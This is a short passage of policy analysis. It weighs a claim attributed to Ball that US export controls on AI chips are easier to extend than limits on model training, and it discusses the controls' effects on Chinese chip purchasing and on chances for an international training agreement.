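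Ball's claim fits the methods better. Each new BIS rule on chips built on the definitions in the last. The government now has officials, units and legal powers for deciding which chips may go abroad, but very little of this for deciding which models an American company may train. A new limit on exports will therefore usually be easier to propose than a limit on training.

The claim is also partly right about China. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and allowing H200 sales did not bring many of their orders back. An international limit on training would be harder to agree on if China distrusts the security features in American chips.
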